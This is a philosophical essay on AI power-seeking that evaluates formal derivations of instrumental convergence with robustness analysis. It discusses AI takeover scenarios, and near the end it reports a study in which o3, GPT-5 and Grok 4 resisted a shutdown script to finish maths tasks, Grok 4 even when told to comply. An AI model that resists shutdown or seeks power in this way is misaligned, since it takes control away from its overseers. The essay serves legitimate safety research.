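Someone can accept one argument and reject the other. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls natural selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures but says instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

The two arguments also lead to different predictions. The selection argument predicts which traits will become common in a population over generations. A program that is tedious to uninstall can spread even if it has no goals. An AI might have a very good reason to resist shutdown, but such AIs would be rare if people deleted every one that tried. If developers built only one powerful AI and never copied it, selection would have no population to act on, but Bostrom's argument would still apply.

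Even where both arguments predict self-preservation, they predict different kinds. Boudry and Friederich describe the drives that blind selection produces as instinctive, so an AI that evolved this way might value its survival for its own sake. If it played chess, it might resist being replaced by a better program, unlike an AI that only wanted good chess to be played.

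## What the derivations have in common and where they differ

To apply Weisberg's procedure, we must find out whether the derivations share a result and what in them produces it. The table compares ten derivations on six assumptions. "Single agent" means a derivation treats everyone else as part of the environment. "Free options" means it assumes no special disadvantage in having the larger option set. A derivation depends on counting if its result could change when we split one outcome into two or merge two into one.

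| Derivation | Maximizing agent | Goals only about outcomes | Symmetric goal distribution | Free options | Single agent | Depends on counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro: basic drives | Yes, after it redesigns itself | Mostly | No | No | No | No |
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares: resource model | Yes | Yes, final states | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turner and colleagues: optimal policies | Yes | Yes, states visited | Yes, by permutation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
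| Turner and Tadepalli: retargetable agents | No | Yes | Yes, by permutation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Krakovna and Kramar: trained agents | Yes | Yes, states visited | For unseen states | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Klyubin and colleagues: empowerment | No | No goals | No goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gallow: random desires | Yes | No | Yes, with independent values | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tarsney: decision trees | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | When comparing copies |
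| Kreps: menus | As if | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks: natural selection | No | No | No | No | No | No |

No assumption is common to all the derivations. Some of Turner and Tadepalli's agents choose at random, empowerment doesn't use goals, and selection acts on programs whether or not they have goals. Half of the derivations don't assume a symmetric distribution over goals. For example, Omohundro claims that resources help with almost all goals but doesn't say how to count goals. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove what an agent will do if its goal meets their conditions, but don't say how many goals do.

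The assumptions that options are free and that there is only one agent are the most common, and only Omohundro and the selection argument do without them. Both assumptions are hard to believe of the real world. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that their model can handle several agents only if the main agent has general methods for predicting the effects of its actions in regions where others live. The agents that Turner and colleagues and Gallow describe may dislike something on the way to a larger option set, but because their goals are random, they are just as likely to enjoy it, so these effects cancel out on average.

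### The best of a larger set

Adding options to a set can't make the best one worse, because the old best option is still there. Most of the derivations use this fact. Benson-Tilsen and Soares write that resources "are never detrimental" because they can only increase an agent's freedom of action. Turner and colleagues define optimal value as a maximum over the visit distributions available from a state, and Tarsney values a position by the best lottery available there. Gallow's sophisticated agent compares today's prize with the best later one. Kreps's formula adds up maxima, one for each possible taste. Empowerment is also a maximum, and a new action can't lower it, because the agent can give that action a probability of zero.

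Omohundro's case for survival fits the same pattern, because a chess robot that stays on can still do nothing.

Two of the derivations work differently. Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser doesn't take advantage of having a better best option. Hendrycks relies on the usefulness of options only to explain why powerful AIs would spread.

To find out how much a larger set helps, we need to assign values to the options. Suppose an agent has k options whose values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. All k values are below x with probability xᵏ, so the best one is above x with probability 1 − xᵏ. Adding this up over x from 0 to 1 gives the average value of the best option:

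1 − 1/(k + 1) = k/(k + 1)

Turner and colleagues calculate POWER using an average value of 1/2 for one option and 2/3 for the better of two.

To predict a choice between two sets, we can do without the uniform distribution. Suppose one set has m options, a separate set has n, and the goal distribution is symmetric, with no ties. Each of the m + n options is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent chooses the first set with probability

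m/(m + n)

This one formula gives many of the figures in the separate derivations, including the two thirds in the two-door example and the 90 percent chance of waiting in Gallow's game with ten prizes.

With uniform values, the two formulas agree when n = 1. A random value between 0 and 1 is below x with probability x, so the average value of the best of k options equals the probability that it beats one more option. In this special case, POWER, which measures how well off an agent can expect to be, is also the probability that the agent would choose its present position over one fixed alternative.

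### What one more option is worth

The same formula shows how quickly the benefit of extra options can shrink. The kth option raises the average value of the best one by 1/(k(k + 1)):

| Number of options | Average value of the best | Added by the last option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |

Suppose an agent, like Kreps's diner, must collect options before it learns which one it will want. If collecting each option uses up 0.02 units of utility, the agent stops at six, because the seventh would add only 0.018.

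An agent that already knows its goal will accept a new option only if it is better than every option the agent already has by more than the new option costs. If an agent with nine options is offered a tenth for free, no goal gives it a reason to refuse. The tenth option is the best one for 10 percent of goals and makes no difference for the other 90 percent. But if the tenth option costs 0.01, the agent accepts it for only 9 percent of goals, and if it costs 0.1, for only 3.5 percent. Even a very small cost can therefore lead most agents to decline an option that none would refuse for free.

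How fast the benefit shrinks depends on the goal distribution. If the values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 and no upper limit, the kth option adds 1/k to the average value of the best one. The tenth option then adds 10 percent of an average option's value, compared with less than 2 percent in the uniform case. In the Bit Universe, the benefit may not shrink at all, because each extra bit of fuel adds as much utility as the last if there are plenty of 0s left to flip.

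This difference matters for arguments about catastrophe. With uniform values, an agent that has nine options can gain only another 0.1 on average, however many it adds, so for a typical goal even modest concern for people could outweigh the gain. If gains add up without limit, they will eventually outweigh any fixed amount of concern. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for misalignment in which an agent values some goal so much that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people. We can't tell from the shared mathematics whether an agent's goals are like this.

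### Several properties called power

The derivations reach conclusions about resources, POWER, bits of control, later choices and sets of lotteries. These often go together, but they can come apart. Suppose one agent is locked in a vault forever with a million dollars. Another must fill in nine yes-or-no boxes on a form that nobody will read. A third can walk through any of four doors, each leading to a different final state. If we look only at where each agent ends up, and use uniform rewards for POWER, we get:

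| Measure | Vault | Form | Four doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $1 million | None | None |
| Later choices | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Final outcomes within reach | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| POWER | 1/2 | 1/2 | 4/5 |

None of the three agents has power over other people, though the one in the vault is the richest, the one with the form has the most choices to make, and the one facing the doors has the most control over what happens.

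Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three kinds of power in a way that makes this gap clearer:

- Resource control power is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to humanity, and to direct what other agents do.
- Goal robust power is being in a position to achieve one's own goal even if circumstances change. (This robustness is a property of an agent's plans, unlike Weisberg's, which concerns agreement between models.) A traveller with money for a taxi has more of it than one who will be stranded if the bus breaks down.
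- Goal agnostic power is being likely to get what one wants, as judged by an observer who doesn't know what that is.

POWER, empowerment and Tarsney's lottery sets are closest to goal agnostic power. Omohundro's drives are closer to goal robust power, since each is supposed to help an agent achieve the goal it already has. The resource model is closest to resource control power, but its theorems apply equally to a region where nobody lives. Levinstein and Rushing think we should worry most about resource control power, and argue that planning well for a goal need not lead to it.

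Their example of the US presidency shows why. A president controls more resources than almost anyone, but the job would get in the way of playing professional baseball or avoiding the press. They expect most people would accept an easy $10 million but many would actively avoid becoming president. Similarly, they suggest that an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi might seize chip factories, but it might also prefer a healthy economy that keeps making and improving chips. Or it might send hardy microbes that calculate pi throughout the galaxy, because the microbes would be harder to wipe out.

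The microbes are not very reassuring, since an AI that filled the galaxy with them would probably affect people's prospects too. Levinstein and Rushing also describe cases in which taking over could be the AI's best plan, such as when it sees people as a threat to its survival or needs large amounts of a raw material that people also need. They put the chance that an advanced AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence at 25 percent. This is a personal estimate that doesn't follow from any of the theorems, but their distinction doesn't depend on it.

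### The result that remains

Most of the derivations share a result if "power" means a larger option set, but they don't if it means resources or control over people. Under the option-set definition, survival, information and resources count as power when they keep more options open, which has to be shown separately for each. Gallow derives a different result, a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, which can work against keeping options open.

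In Weisberg's conditional form, the robust theorem is:

*Other things equal, if an agent picks the best of its available options by one fixed standard, and one course of action leaves open every option that another does and more, then the agent can do at least as well by taking the first course, whatever its goal.*

Omohundro, the resource model and Kreps all support this theorem without a goal distribution. The theorem is a version of Goal Realization, the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals. It doesn't imply that an agent will choose the larger option set, because the agent may be indifferent. The "one fixed standard" condition excludes dieters who do better with a shorter menu and agents that judge each day by that day's goal.

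A symmetric goal distribution gives us a second part:

*If the agent's goal also comes from a symmetric distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose a course of action as another if the first course's option set contains a copy of the second's.*

Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for Markov decision processes, and Tarsney proves it for decision trees. The result is a weak version of Goal Pursuit, the claim about what agents are likely to do. "At least as likely" cannot be strengthened to "more likely" because, in one of Tarsney's examples, the extra lottery attracts only agents that would have chosen the larger set anyway. The theorem does not apply when neither set contains a copy of the other, and Tarsney's impossibility result rules out a general measure that would cover every such case.

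Neither part mentions people. Arguments about existential risk rely on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and to reach that we would have to add that disempowering people leaves an agent with more options, and that the agent wants those options enough to accept the downsides.

### When having more options costs something

Weisberg's last step is to find what defeats the theorem. It can fail when gaining options has a drawback, because the larger set then contains worse versions of the original options instead of the options themselves. Gallow mentions the drawbacks of having more options to choose from, and delay is another. In one of his examples, an agent wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, so if it stops to gather resources or improve its mind, it does worse by its own standard.

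Some derivations assume that an agent gives up nothing to get or keep options. Dropping that assumption affects all of them, but in different ways. The resource model is partly protected because its theorems cover only "cheap lunches", plans that return at least the resources they use. The long-run theorems by Turner and colleagues still hold if getting the options means any finite one-time loss of reward, but not if keeping them reduces reward at every step. Suppose an agent can settle in any of nine outcomes on one side of a fork or in a single outcome on the other, with each outcome's reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. It chooses the larger side 90 percent of the time. If staying on that side reduces reward by 0.1 at every step, the figure falls to 80 percent, and with a reduction of 0.5 it falls to 40 percent. Empowerment ignores what an agent gives up for its options,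 so an agent built to maximize it might give up far more than those options are worth to anyone.

Omohundro's argument already includes a limit of this kind. Under the "resource balance principle" in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives*, a system should divide its resources so that a small addition to any part would increase expected utility by the same amount. Otherwise, it could gain by moving resources to the part where they would add more. Omohundro's agent has a drive to acquire resources, but by the same reasoning it should stop gathering power once the next unit of effort would achieve more if spent directly on its goal.

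### When other agents respond

An agent acting alone can ignore any option it doesn't want. But when other agents can see its options and react to them, an extra option can hurt the agent even if it never uses it. Suppose two AIs want the same mine. If both dig, each loses 10. If one withdraws, it gets 0 and the other gains 5. An AI that visibly disables its own ability to withdraw can expect its rival to withdraw, so it gains 5. If it keeps that ability and the rival disables its own, it gets 0.

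This defeats the first part of the theorem in all eight derivations that assume a single agent, unless the model already includes the rival's response in the outcome of each course of action. Omohundro accepts that an agent may give itself a desire for revenge to make its threats believable. The selection argument starts from competition, so it doesn't rely on the single-agent assumption either.

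Rivals can also make power harder to gain. Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro's website, describes a contest in which each agent makes itself so complex that its competitors waste resources trying to understand it. The site calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and suggests that the waste would give all sides an incentive to coexist peacefully. Weaker agents might survive alongside stronger ones, because posing hard problems appears to be easier than solving them. This depends on an unproved assumption in computer science that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. Complexity also wouldn't protect a weak agent that a rival could destroy without understanding.

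### When agents care about their own acts

The first part of the theorem assumes that an agent would value an option equally whichever course of action led to it. But an agent that dislikes seizing power might prefer an outcome it reached honestly to the same outcome reached by force. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the more direct example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. Using more resources works against that goal, whatever else those resources make possible.

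This defeater affects the resource model, where only final states have value, and it means Tarsney's result about interiority is no longer certain. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so their agents can object to an act only if a later state records it. Gallow's agents can care about their own acts from the start, which is one reason his conclusions are weaker. The defeater doesn't affect empowerment as a measure, because empowerment is defined without goals.

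The second part of the theorem is less vulnerable. Tarsney points out that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a liking for it. The two then balance out, and an agent may still be more likely to choose the larger option set. But this reply fails once we have a reason to expect one attitude more than the other, as when a developer deliberately trains an AI to dislike seizing power.

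### When goals aren't random

The second part of the theorem can fail if training makes some goals more likely than others. We then have to replace m/(m + n) with the sum of the chances that each option in the larger set is the agent's favourite. This sum can be anything from 0 to 1, however many options there are, so power-seeking could be less or more likely than the count implies. It could be more likely, for example, if developers train an AI only on tasks that it must stay switched on to finish, because nearly every goal it could plausibly learn might then favour staying on.

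The affected derivations are those by Turner and colleagues, Turner and Tadepalli, Krakovna and Kramar, Gallow, and Tarsney. Krakovna and Kramar allow for training but still assume that rewards for unseen states are random. Omohundro, the resource model and Kreps are not directly affected because they don't use a goal distribution. But without one, we can't use them to work out how many agents would want the extra options enough to pursue them.

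### When we count outcomes differently

The formula m/(m + n) gives a different answer if we merge several outcomes into one or split one into several. Thorstad's Dreamland, for example, splits shutdown into several outcomes.

The nine-box form shows how large the effect can be. If nobody cares what the form looks like, every completed form counts as the same outcome, so the agent's empowerment is 0 bits and its POWER is 1/2. If we treat every completed form as a different outcome, there are 2⁹ = 512 outcomes, so the agent's empowerment is 9 bits and its POWER is 512/513. Regrouping outcomes therefore affects empowerment and every derivation that relies on symmetric goals. It also affects Turner and Tadepalli's random chooser, whose chance of survival depends only on the number of outcomes.

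The first part of the theorem still holds when we merge outcomes. If one option set contains another, it still does after merging, though the two sets may become equal. Splitting outcomes can make this part fail, but only if the finer description separates outcomes by how the agent reached them, so that an option available after one course of action is no longer available after the other.

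## How much the agreement between derivations adds

Most of the derivations rely on the fact that the best option in a set can't get worse when the set grows. Even so, someone who has read ten arguments for a conclusion will usually be more confident in it than someone who has read one. Whether they should be depends on whether agreement between false models is evidence about the world, which philosophers of science dispute.

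### Can false models support a conclusion?

Levins thought that false models could establish a conclusion by agreeing on it, as long as their falsehoods were independent. Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that agreement between models establishes a conclusion only if we know that one of the models is true. Suppose three old maps disagree about the length of a river but agree that it flows north. If we know that one of the maps is accurate, the river flows north, even if we can't tell which map to trust. But if we know only that all three contain mistakes, the mapmakers may have copied the river's direction from the same bad source. Agreement might then reflect, in Orzack and Sober's words, "something common among the frameworks and not something about the world".

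The models of power-seeking make assumptions that are known to be false of real AI systems, such as that the system exists in a universe of sealed regions, or that it moves through a small, fixed set of states and always chooses perfectly.

Weisberg accepts much of this in his reply. He holds that his four-step procedure identifies robust theorems but doesn't confirm them. Their support comes from what he calls low-level confirmation, the evidence that justifies using a modelling framework. Biologists, for example, had reason to think that equations could describe growing populations before anyone derived the Volterra principle from them. For the derivations about power, the corresponding evidence would have to show that utilities, rewards and option sets describe AI agents well.

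Bycroft (2010) argues in *Going Outside the Model* that this reply misses the more serious criticism, that it is hard to ensure that models are independent. *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), by three philosophers of economics, tries to meet that criticism. It separates a model's substantial assumptions, which describe a causal mechanism, from its tractability assumptions, which only make the mathematics solvable. It then argues that models can share substantial assumptions while the falsehoods in their tractability assumptions remain independent.

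Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, illustrate this with the result that economic activity clusters geographically when economies of scale are high, market power is strong and transport costs are low. Some models assume that transport costs rise linearly with distance, and others assume that part of each shipment melts away in transit, like an iceberg. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but both kinds of model also include the realistic assumption that sending goods farther costs more. Economists have no reason to expect the two unrealistic assumptions to distort the result in the same way, so if clustering appears in both kinds of model, it probably doesn't come from either of them.

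Kuorikoski and colleagues don't claim that robustness analysis can replace evidence. They say that it makes sense only when the substantial assumptions are at least reasonably realistic, and that we can't learn anything from it about causes beyond what those assumptions already contain.

### Why models are unlike bathroom scales

In *The epistemic value of independent lies* (2021), the philosopher Margherita Harris argues that models can't be independent in the way this argument needs. She compares them with bathroom scales. If several scales from different manufacturers all show that a person weighs 300 pounds, it would be a remarkable coincidence if different faults had produced the same wrong reading. The person's weight explains the agreement because it causes each reading. The world doesn't cause a model's result in this way, so a theorem about imaginary agents would have the same conclusion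 even if every real agent avoided power.

Her main objection is to an assumption about probabilities in the 2010 argument. The argument requires that, once we know a result is true of the world, learning that one model gives that result should not change how strongly we expect another model to give it. She argues that it should, because the models share their substantial assumptions. For example, if we learn that a pesticide favours the prey in the original predator equations, we have some reason to expect the same in a version with crowding.

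Harris also considers a weaker requirement. If we already know that the result depends on the shared mechanism in the real world, learning that one model gives the result seems to be weaker evidence that the next one will. But models usually share some simplifications too, and these still link their results. And where two simplifications compete, such as two formulas for how many prey a predator catches, success with one may suggest that the other is wrong, which would lower our expectation that a model using the other formula will give the result.

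*Derivational Robustness and Independence* calls her criticism cogent but replies that models don't have to be independent for their agreement to raise our confidence a little. Lehtinen (2026) develops this reply in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, arguing that a new derivation strengthens the link between the shared core and the result if it shows that an assumption that might have been necessary is not. People learn more from this the more seriously they suspected that the result depended on the assumption, and almost nothing if they already thought it irrelevant. Lehtinen concedes that the support "may never be very strong", and that without evidence about the world it extends only to the link between core and result.

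Lehtinen also answers an objection by McLoone, Orzack and Sober (2025) that is especially relevant to theorems. A theorem is true whether or not anyone has proved it, so a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a new proof. The reply is that people are not perfect reasoners. For example, people learned from Turner and Tadepalli's theorem what follows from certain assumptions, but not whether real agents satisfy them.

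### Ruling out other explanations

Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, argues that a new result helps when it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier ones, whether or not the results are independent. His example is Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in water, which the botanist Robert Brown observed in pollen grains in 1827. Einstein later attributed it to collisions with molecules, but another possible explanation was a sexual drive in the pollen. Seeing inorganic particles jitter in the same way ruled out that explanation, which more observations of pollen could not have done.

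By this standard, some of the derivations about power add more than others. The agents in Turner and colleagues' model might tend to avoid shutdown because they choose perfectly, but Turner and Tadepalli ruled out that explanation. Another possible explanation is that the permutation count gives every rearrangement of a goal equal weight, and new choice rules can't test that.

Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, doubts that Schupbach's account works for models that make incompatible assumptions about the same thing. Harris argues that the models' agreement supports a claim about the world only if they agree because the claim is true and they are all adequate for detecting that. If the differences between the models matter, at most one model can be adequate. If they don't matter, the models would have agreed anyway, so adding another provides no new information.

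She illustrates both possibilities with a murder investigation. In Room A, exactly one person saw the murder, and the investigator doesn't know who. If people name the same suspect without colluding, each new answer makes it more likely that the witness also named that suspect. In Room B, either everyone saw the murder or nobody did, and they have all agreed to give the same answer, so the investigator learns nothing by asking more than one person.

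Room A gives some support for relying on agreement between derivations. Not every model has to be adequate, as long as enough models are consulted and at least one of them is adequate. But if every model of what agents would choose shares an assumption that real agents don't satisfy, adding more models of the same kind won't help.

### Group selection and illusory robustness

Something like this happened in biology with group selection, in which a trait spreads because groups that have it do better than other groups, even if it harms individuals within their own group. By the 1970s biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, and almost all implied that it would rarely matter in nature. But when Michael Wade bred flour beetles in the laboratory, he found that selection between groups could have large effects.

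In *A Critical Review of the Models of Group Selection* (1978), Wade then examined the models and found that they shared assumptions unfavourable to group selection. Wimsatt, who retold the case in 1981, counted twelve models and five such assumptions. Each model made at least three of the five.

One of these assumptions was that animals leaving their groups mix in a common pool, from which new groups draw their founders at random. This mixing removes most of the differences between groups, and selection between groups depends on those differences. Suppose that 80 percent of the animals in one group help others at their own expense, compared with 20 percent in another group of the same size. If both groups send equal numbers of animals into the pool, about half the pool will be helpers, and new groups will start out much alike. If founders from each group stay together instead, the new groups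 will start with about 80 and 20 percent helpers.

Wimsatt used the case as a warning about illusory robustness. The modellers included both sympathisers and sceptics of group selection, so a shared dislike of the idea couldn't explain their choices. Wimsatt blamed a habit of studying individuals closely while simplifying what went on between groups. Wade found the problem because an experiment produced a different result from the models, which led him to re-examine their assumptions. Having many models by different people had not exposed it.

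The derivations about power also share assumptions. One of the most common is that options are free, which has a similar one-sided effect because it makes power more attractive.

### Four sources and one flaw

A small calculation shows how much a shared flaw can matter. Suppose we are initially 20 percent confident that capable AI agents would tend to seek power, and we consult sources that each support or reject this claim. Each source has a 50 percent chance of being reliable. A reliable source supports the claim if it is true and rejects it otherwise, while an unreliable source supports it half the time, whether or not it is true.

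A source supports the claim with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if it is false. Each supporting source therefore triples the odds that the claim is true. The odds start at 1 to 4, so one source raises them to 3 to 4, a probability of 43 percent. Four separate sources raise them to 81 to 4, or 95 percent.

Now suppose that all four share one flaw, so they track the truth together or fail together, and give the same answer when they fail. This is Room B. The second, third and fourth sources add nothing, and our confidence stays at 43 percent. There are also cases in between:

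| Four sources that all support the claim | Odds multiplied by | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each can fail separately | 81 | 95% |
| All fail together, but then answer at random separately | 17 | 81% |
| Two pairs, and each pair fails together and answers alike | 9 | 69% |
| All fail together and answer alike | 3 | 43% |

The difference between 81 and 43 percent comes entirely from how the sources fail. Harris points out that a standard proof of the value of agreement, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, assumes that unreliable instruments give random results. That may be reasonable for broken scales, but models that share a false assumption are more likely to go wrong in the same direction, as the models of group selection did.

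Usually we don't know whether sources share a flaw, and even a small chance that they do matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that all four fail together and give the same answer, and they are otherwise independent. Their agreement then raises our confidence to 76 percent, instead of the 95 percent it would reach if there were no such chance. If the chance is 50 percent, our confidence rises to only 51 percent.

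More agreement can even lower our confidence in the claim. With the same 10 percent suspicion that the sources share a flaw, we end up 56 percent confident if ten sources all support the claim, but only 44 percent if twenty do. Twenty independent sources this unreliable would be very unlikely to all agree, even about something true, so their agreement is a sign that they share a flaw.

These numbers are invented. Unlike a bad witness, who might guess, a derivation "fails" here if its assumptions describe real agents too poorly for its conclusion to be informative about them, and nobody knows how likely that is. The calculation still shows that counting derivations is a poor way to judge their combined weight.

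### Independent mathematics, assumptions and authors

Derivations can be independent in their mathematics, their assumptions or their authors, and each kind of independence protects against a different mistake. Here are some comparisons with the theorems about optimal policies, and one between the two oldest derivations written about AI:

| Derivations | Mathematics | Assumptions behind the result | Authors |
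|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro and the resource model | Prose and algebra | Shared: resources are useful and owning them does no harm | Separate, but the model formalizes Omohundro's argument |
| Optimal policies and retargetable agents | Both count permutations | Shared: permuted goals count equally | Overlapping |
| Optimal policies and Tarsney's decision trees | Different frameworks, similar pairing argument | Shared: goals are symmetric | Separate |
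| Optimal policies and Kreps's menus | Same formula | Shared: the best of a larger set is no worse | Separate, in different fields |
| Optimal policies and natural selection | Different | Partly shared: options are useful | Separate, but both concerned with AI risk |

Deriving a result with independent mathematics protects against an error in any one proof. If Turner and colleagues had made a mistake with discount rates, it would not affect Tarsney's argument, which uses finite decision trees. But the central proofs are short, and few critics doubt them. Thorstad, for example, mostly disputes what the theorems imply about real agents.

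Separate authors are valuable mainly because they are likely to try different assumptions. Kuorikoski and colleagues make this point about modelling in general, and add that a community of modellers will include some who try to show that a result fails. This has happened with instrumental convergence, where Gallow found modest biases and Tarsney proved that power has no complete ranking. We learn more about the limits of the result from their work than we would from another confirmation under the same assumptions.

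Independent assumptions matter most, because the main doubt about the derivations is whether their assumptions fit real agents. They are also the kind of independence the derivations most lack. If we group the derivations by what produces the result, nearly all of them belong to one family, and the selection argument is the best candidate for a second. In the invented calculation, one family gives 43 percent and two give 69 percent, but 69 percent is too high because the selection argument shares a premise with the first family.

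### Models built to agree

Agreement is also weaker evidence when modellers set out to produce it. Houkes and colleagues describe how researchers test a new modelling technique against a known result and change the model if it doesn't reproduce that result. Houkes and Vaesen argue that this happened when Weisberg and Reisman simulated individual animals, replacing a simulation that lacked the Volterra property with a more sophisticated one that had it. This can be a sensible way to develop a technique, but if researchers would have kept adjusting the model until the result appeared, its appearance is no evidence that the result is true.

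Some of the formal work on power started with an idea and built a model to fit it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to formalize Omohundro's argument, so a model in which agents had no use for spare resources would not have served their purpose. Turner and colleagues likewise designed POWER to fit their idea of control. This is a reasonable way to make an idea precise, but it means that the models agree with the original idea partly because they were designed to.

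Models that fail may also never appear in print. In the calculation, a separate source that rejects the claim divides the odds by three, so unseen failures can cancel the published successes:

| Published models that support the claim | Unpublished models that don't | Confidence if we knew about all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 95% |
| 4 | 1 | 87% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% |
| 4 | 4 | 20% |

If four models had failed to produce power-seeking and gone unpublished, the agreement between the published ones would leave our confidence where it started. Nobody has counted the abandoned models, and there may be few. Critics have also published results that go the other way, such as Gallow's result about pairs of acts and Thorstad's Dreamland, so the published record is less one-sided than it would be if only proponents had built models.

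### What the agreement does show

Defenders of robustness analysis are right that the agreement still adds some support after these deductions. A reader of only Turner and colleagues might suspect that the result depends on discounting, an infinite time horizon or optimal choice. Tarsney's trees are finite and have no discounting, and Turner and Tadepalli's agents needn't choose well. The tendency towards larger option sets therefore doesn't depend on the details of any one model. By Lehtinen's standard this is a gain, because people had good reason to suspect some of those details.

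A commenter in an online discussion of the resource model showed the same mixture of caution and confidence. A reviewer had written that the instrumental convergence hypothesis had been proven. The commenter objected that it can't be proven because it isn't a mathematical fact. In the commenter's view, people can only build toy models in which something like it happens, then find out how sensitive the result is to changes in the model and how relevant the model is to reality. The commenter still expected convergence to appear across a wide class of toy models, and expected this to be relevant to reality.

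The expectation about toy models has largely come true, at least for larger option sets. The reason is now well understood, so each further model can add less. Similarly, the hundreds of proofs of Pythagoras's theorem leave no doubt that it holds for triangles on a flat surface, but a surveyor who wants to use it on a hillside still has to measure the slope, however many proofs there are.

A robust theorem can be useful even where its assumptions are false. Kuorikoski and colleagues give the example of an economic theorem that markets are efficient if, among other things, there is no pollution and everyone has complete information. Real markets don't meet these conditions, and economists use the theorem to explain why those markets are inefficient. We can use the theorems about power in a similar way. If an agent with many options in reach doesn't try to keep them, we can ask whether keeping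 them would have a downside for the agent, whether other agents would respond, or whether its goals are far from random.

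## Whether trained AI systems fit the shared assumptions

A robust theorem is conditional, so it applies to a real AI system only if the system has the common structure. The system has to pick the best of its options by one fixed standard and give up nothing to have more options. On Weisberg's account, we also have to show that no other cause blocks the structure's effect.

Low-level confirmation justifies using a modelling framework, but it doesn't show that the structure is present. In Weisberg's example, a biologist has watched a population grow logistically for 20 generations. She could predict that it will keep growing this way, which is reasonable but risky. Low-level confirmation supports a safer claim, that *if* growth stays logistic, the logistic equation will keep making accurate predictions. It also justifies biologists in treating a mathematical dependence in their models as a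 causal one.

A chess program that searches for the highest-scoring move fits the mathematics of utility because its programmers wrote it that way. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model, so whether the mathematics fits is an open question.

Weisberg suggests a shortcut when direct evidence is hard to get. If a varied enough set of models shares the common structure, the real phenomenon very likely has it too, so when we see the predicted effect, we can infer that the structure is probably producing it. This inference is risky for AI because other causes can produce the same effect. Suppose we are 50 percent confident that a model keeps its options open for the sake of its goal, and such a model would resist shutdown in 90 percent of tests. If other models would resist in only 5 percent of tests, seeing resistance raises our confidence to 95 percent. But if confusing instructions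 or imitation of stories would make other models resist in 60 percent of tests, seeing resistance raises our confidence to only 60 percent.

### Do AI systems maximize anything?

Omohundro expected AI systems to become maximizers because other agents are open to sure losses. The full argument uses four conditions on an agent's preferences:

- Completeness: it can compare any two prospects.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
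- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of C instead.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and keep B when C is likely enough.

An agent that meets all four axioms behaves as if it maximizes expected utility. There are arguments that an agent violating any of the first three would accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, but nobody has found such an argument for continuity.

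Suppose an AI wants paperclips but won't accept any risk of killing someone, however small, to make 101 of them instead of 100. Its preferences violate continuity, so it doesn't maximize expected utility. These preferences may be foolish, but they don't expose it to a sure loss. It would refuse many plans for gaining power that a maximizer would accept. The first part of the robust theorem still applies to it because it ranks its options by a fixed standard, but Tarsney's calculation of how much risk an agent would take for power doesn't apply.

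Developers also have little reason to remove every weakness of this kind. They will fix flaws that make a system worse at its work, but a flaw may do no harm if nobody offers the trades that would exploit it.

Even if the argument succeeded, we could predict little from it without knowing something about the agent's goals. Any behaviour maximizes some utility function if outcomes include everything the agent did. For example, an assistant that always obeys its latest instruction maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it obeyed and 0 to all others, yet it would shut down when asked. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have many goals. Staying on might help with one and conflict with another, such as respecting what people want.

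### Shutdown during a maths test

Thorstad examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They asked 13 models to solve a list of maths problems, which each model requested one at a time. Partway through, the model learned that its next request would trigger a shutdown script. If it still answered later problems, the researchers counted it as resisting. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

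An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 percent when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task. The rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, which is accurate when the models are instructed to comply, but all three resisted in most runs without that instruction. He cites a follow-up in which a team at DeepMind told three leading models how to shut themselves down, which eliminated the resistance. Telling them that they would be wiped and replaced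 with a more capable system also eliminated it.

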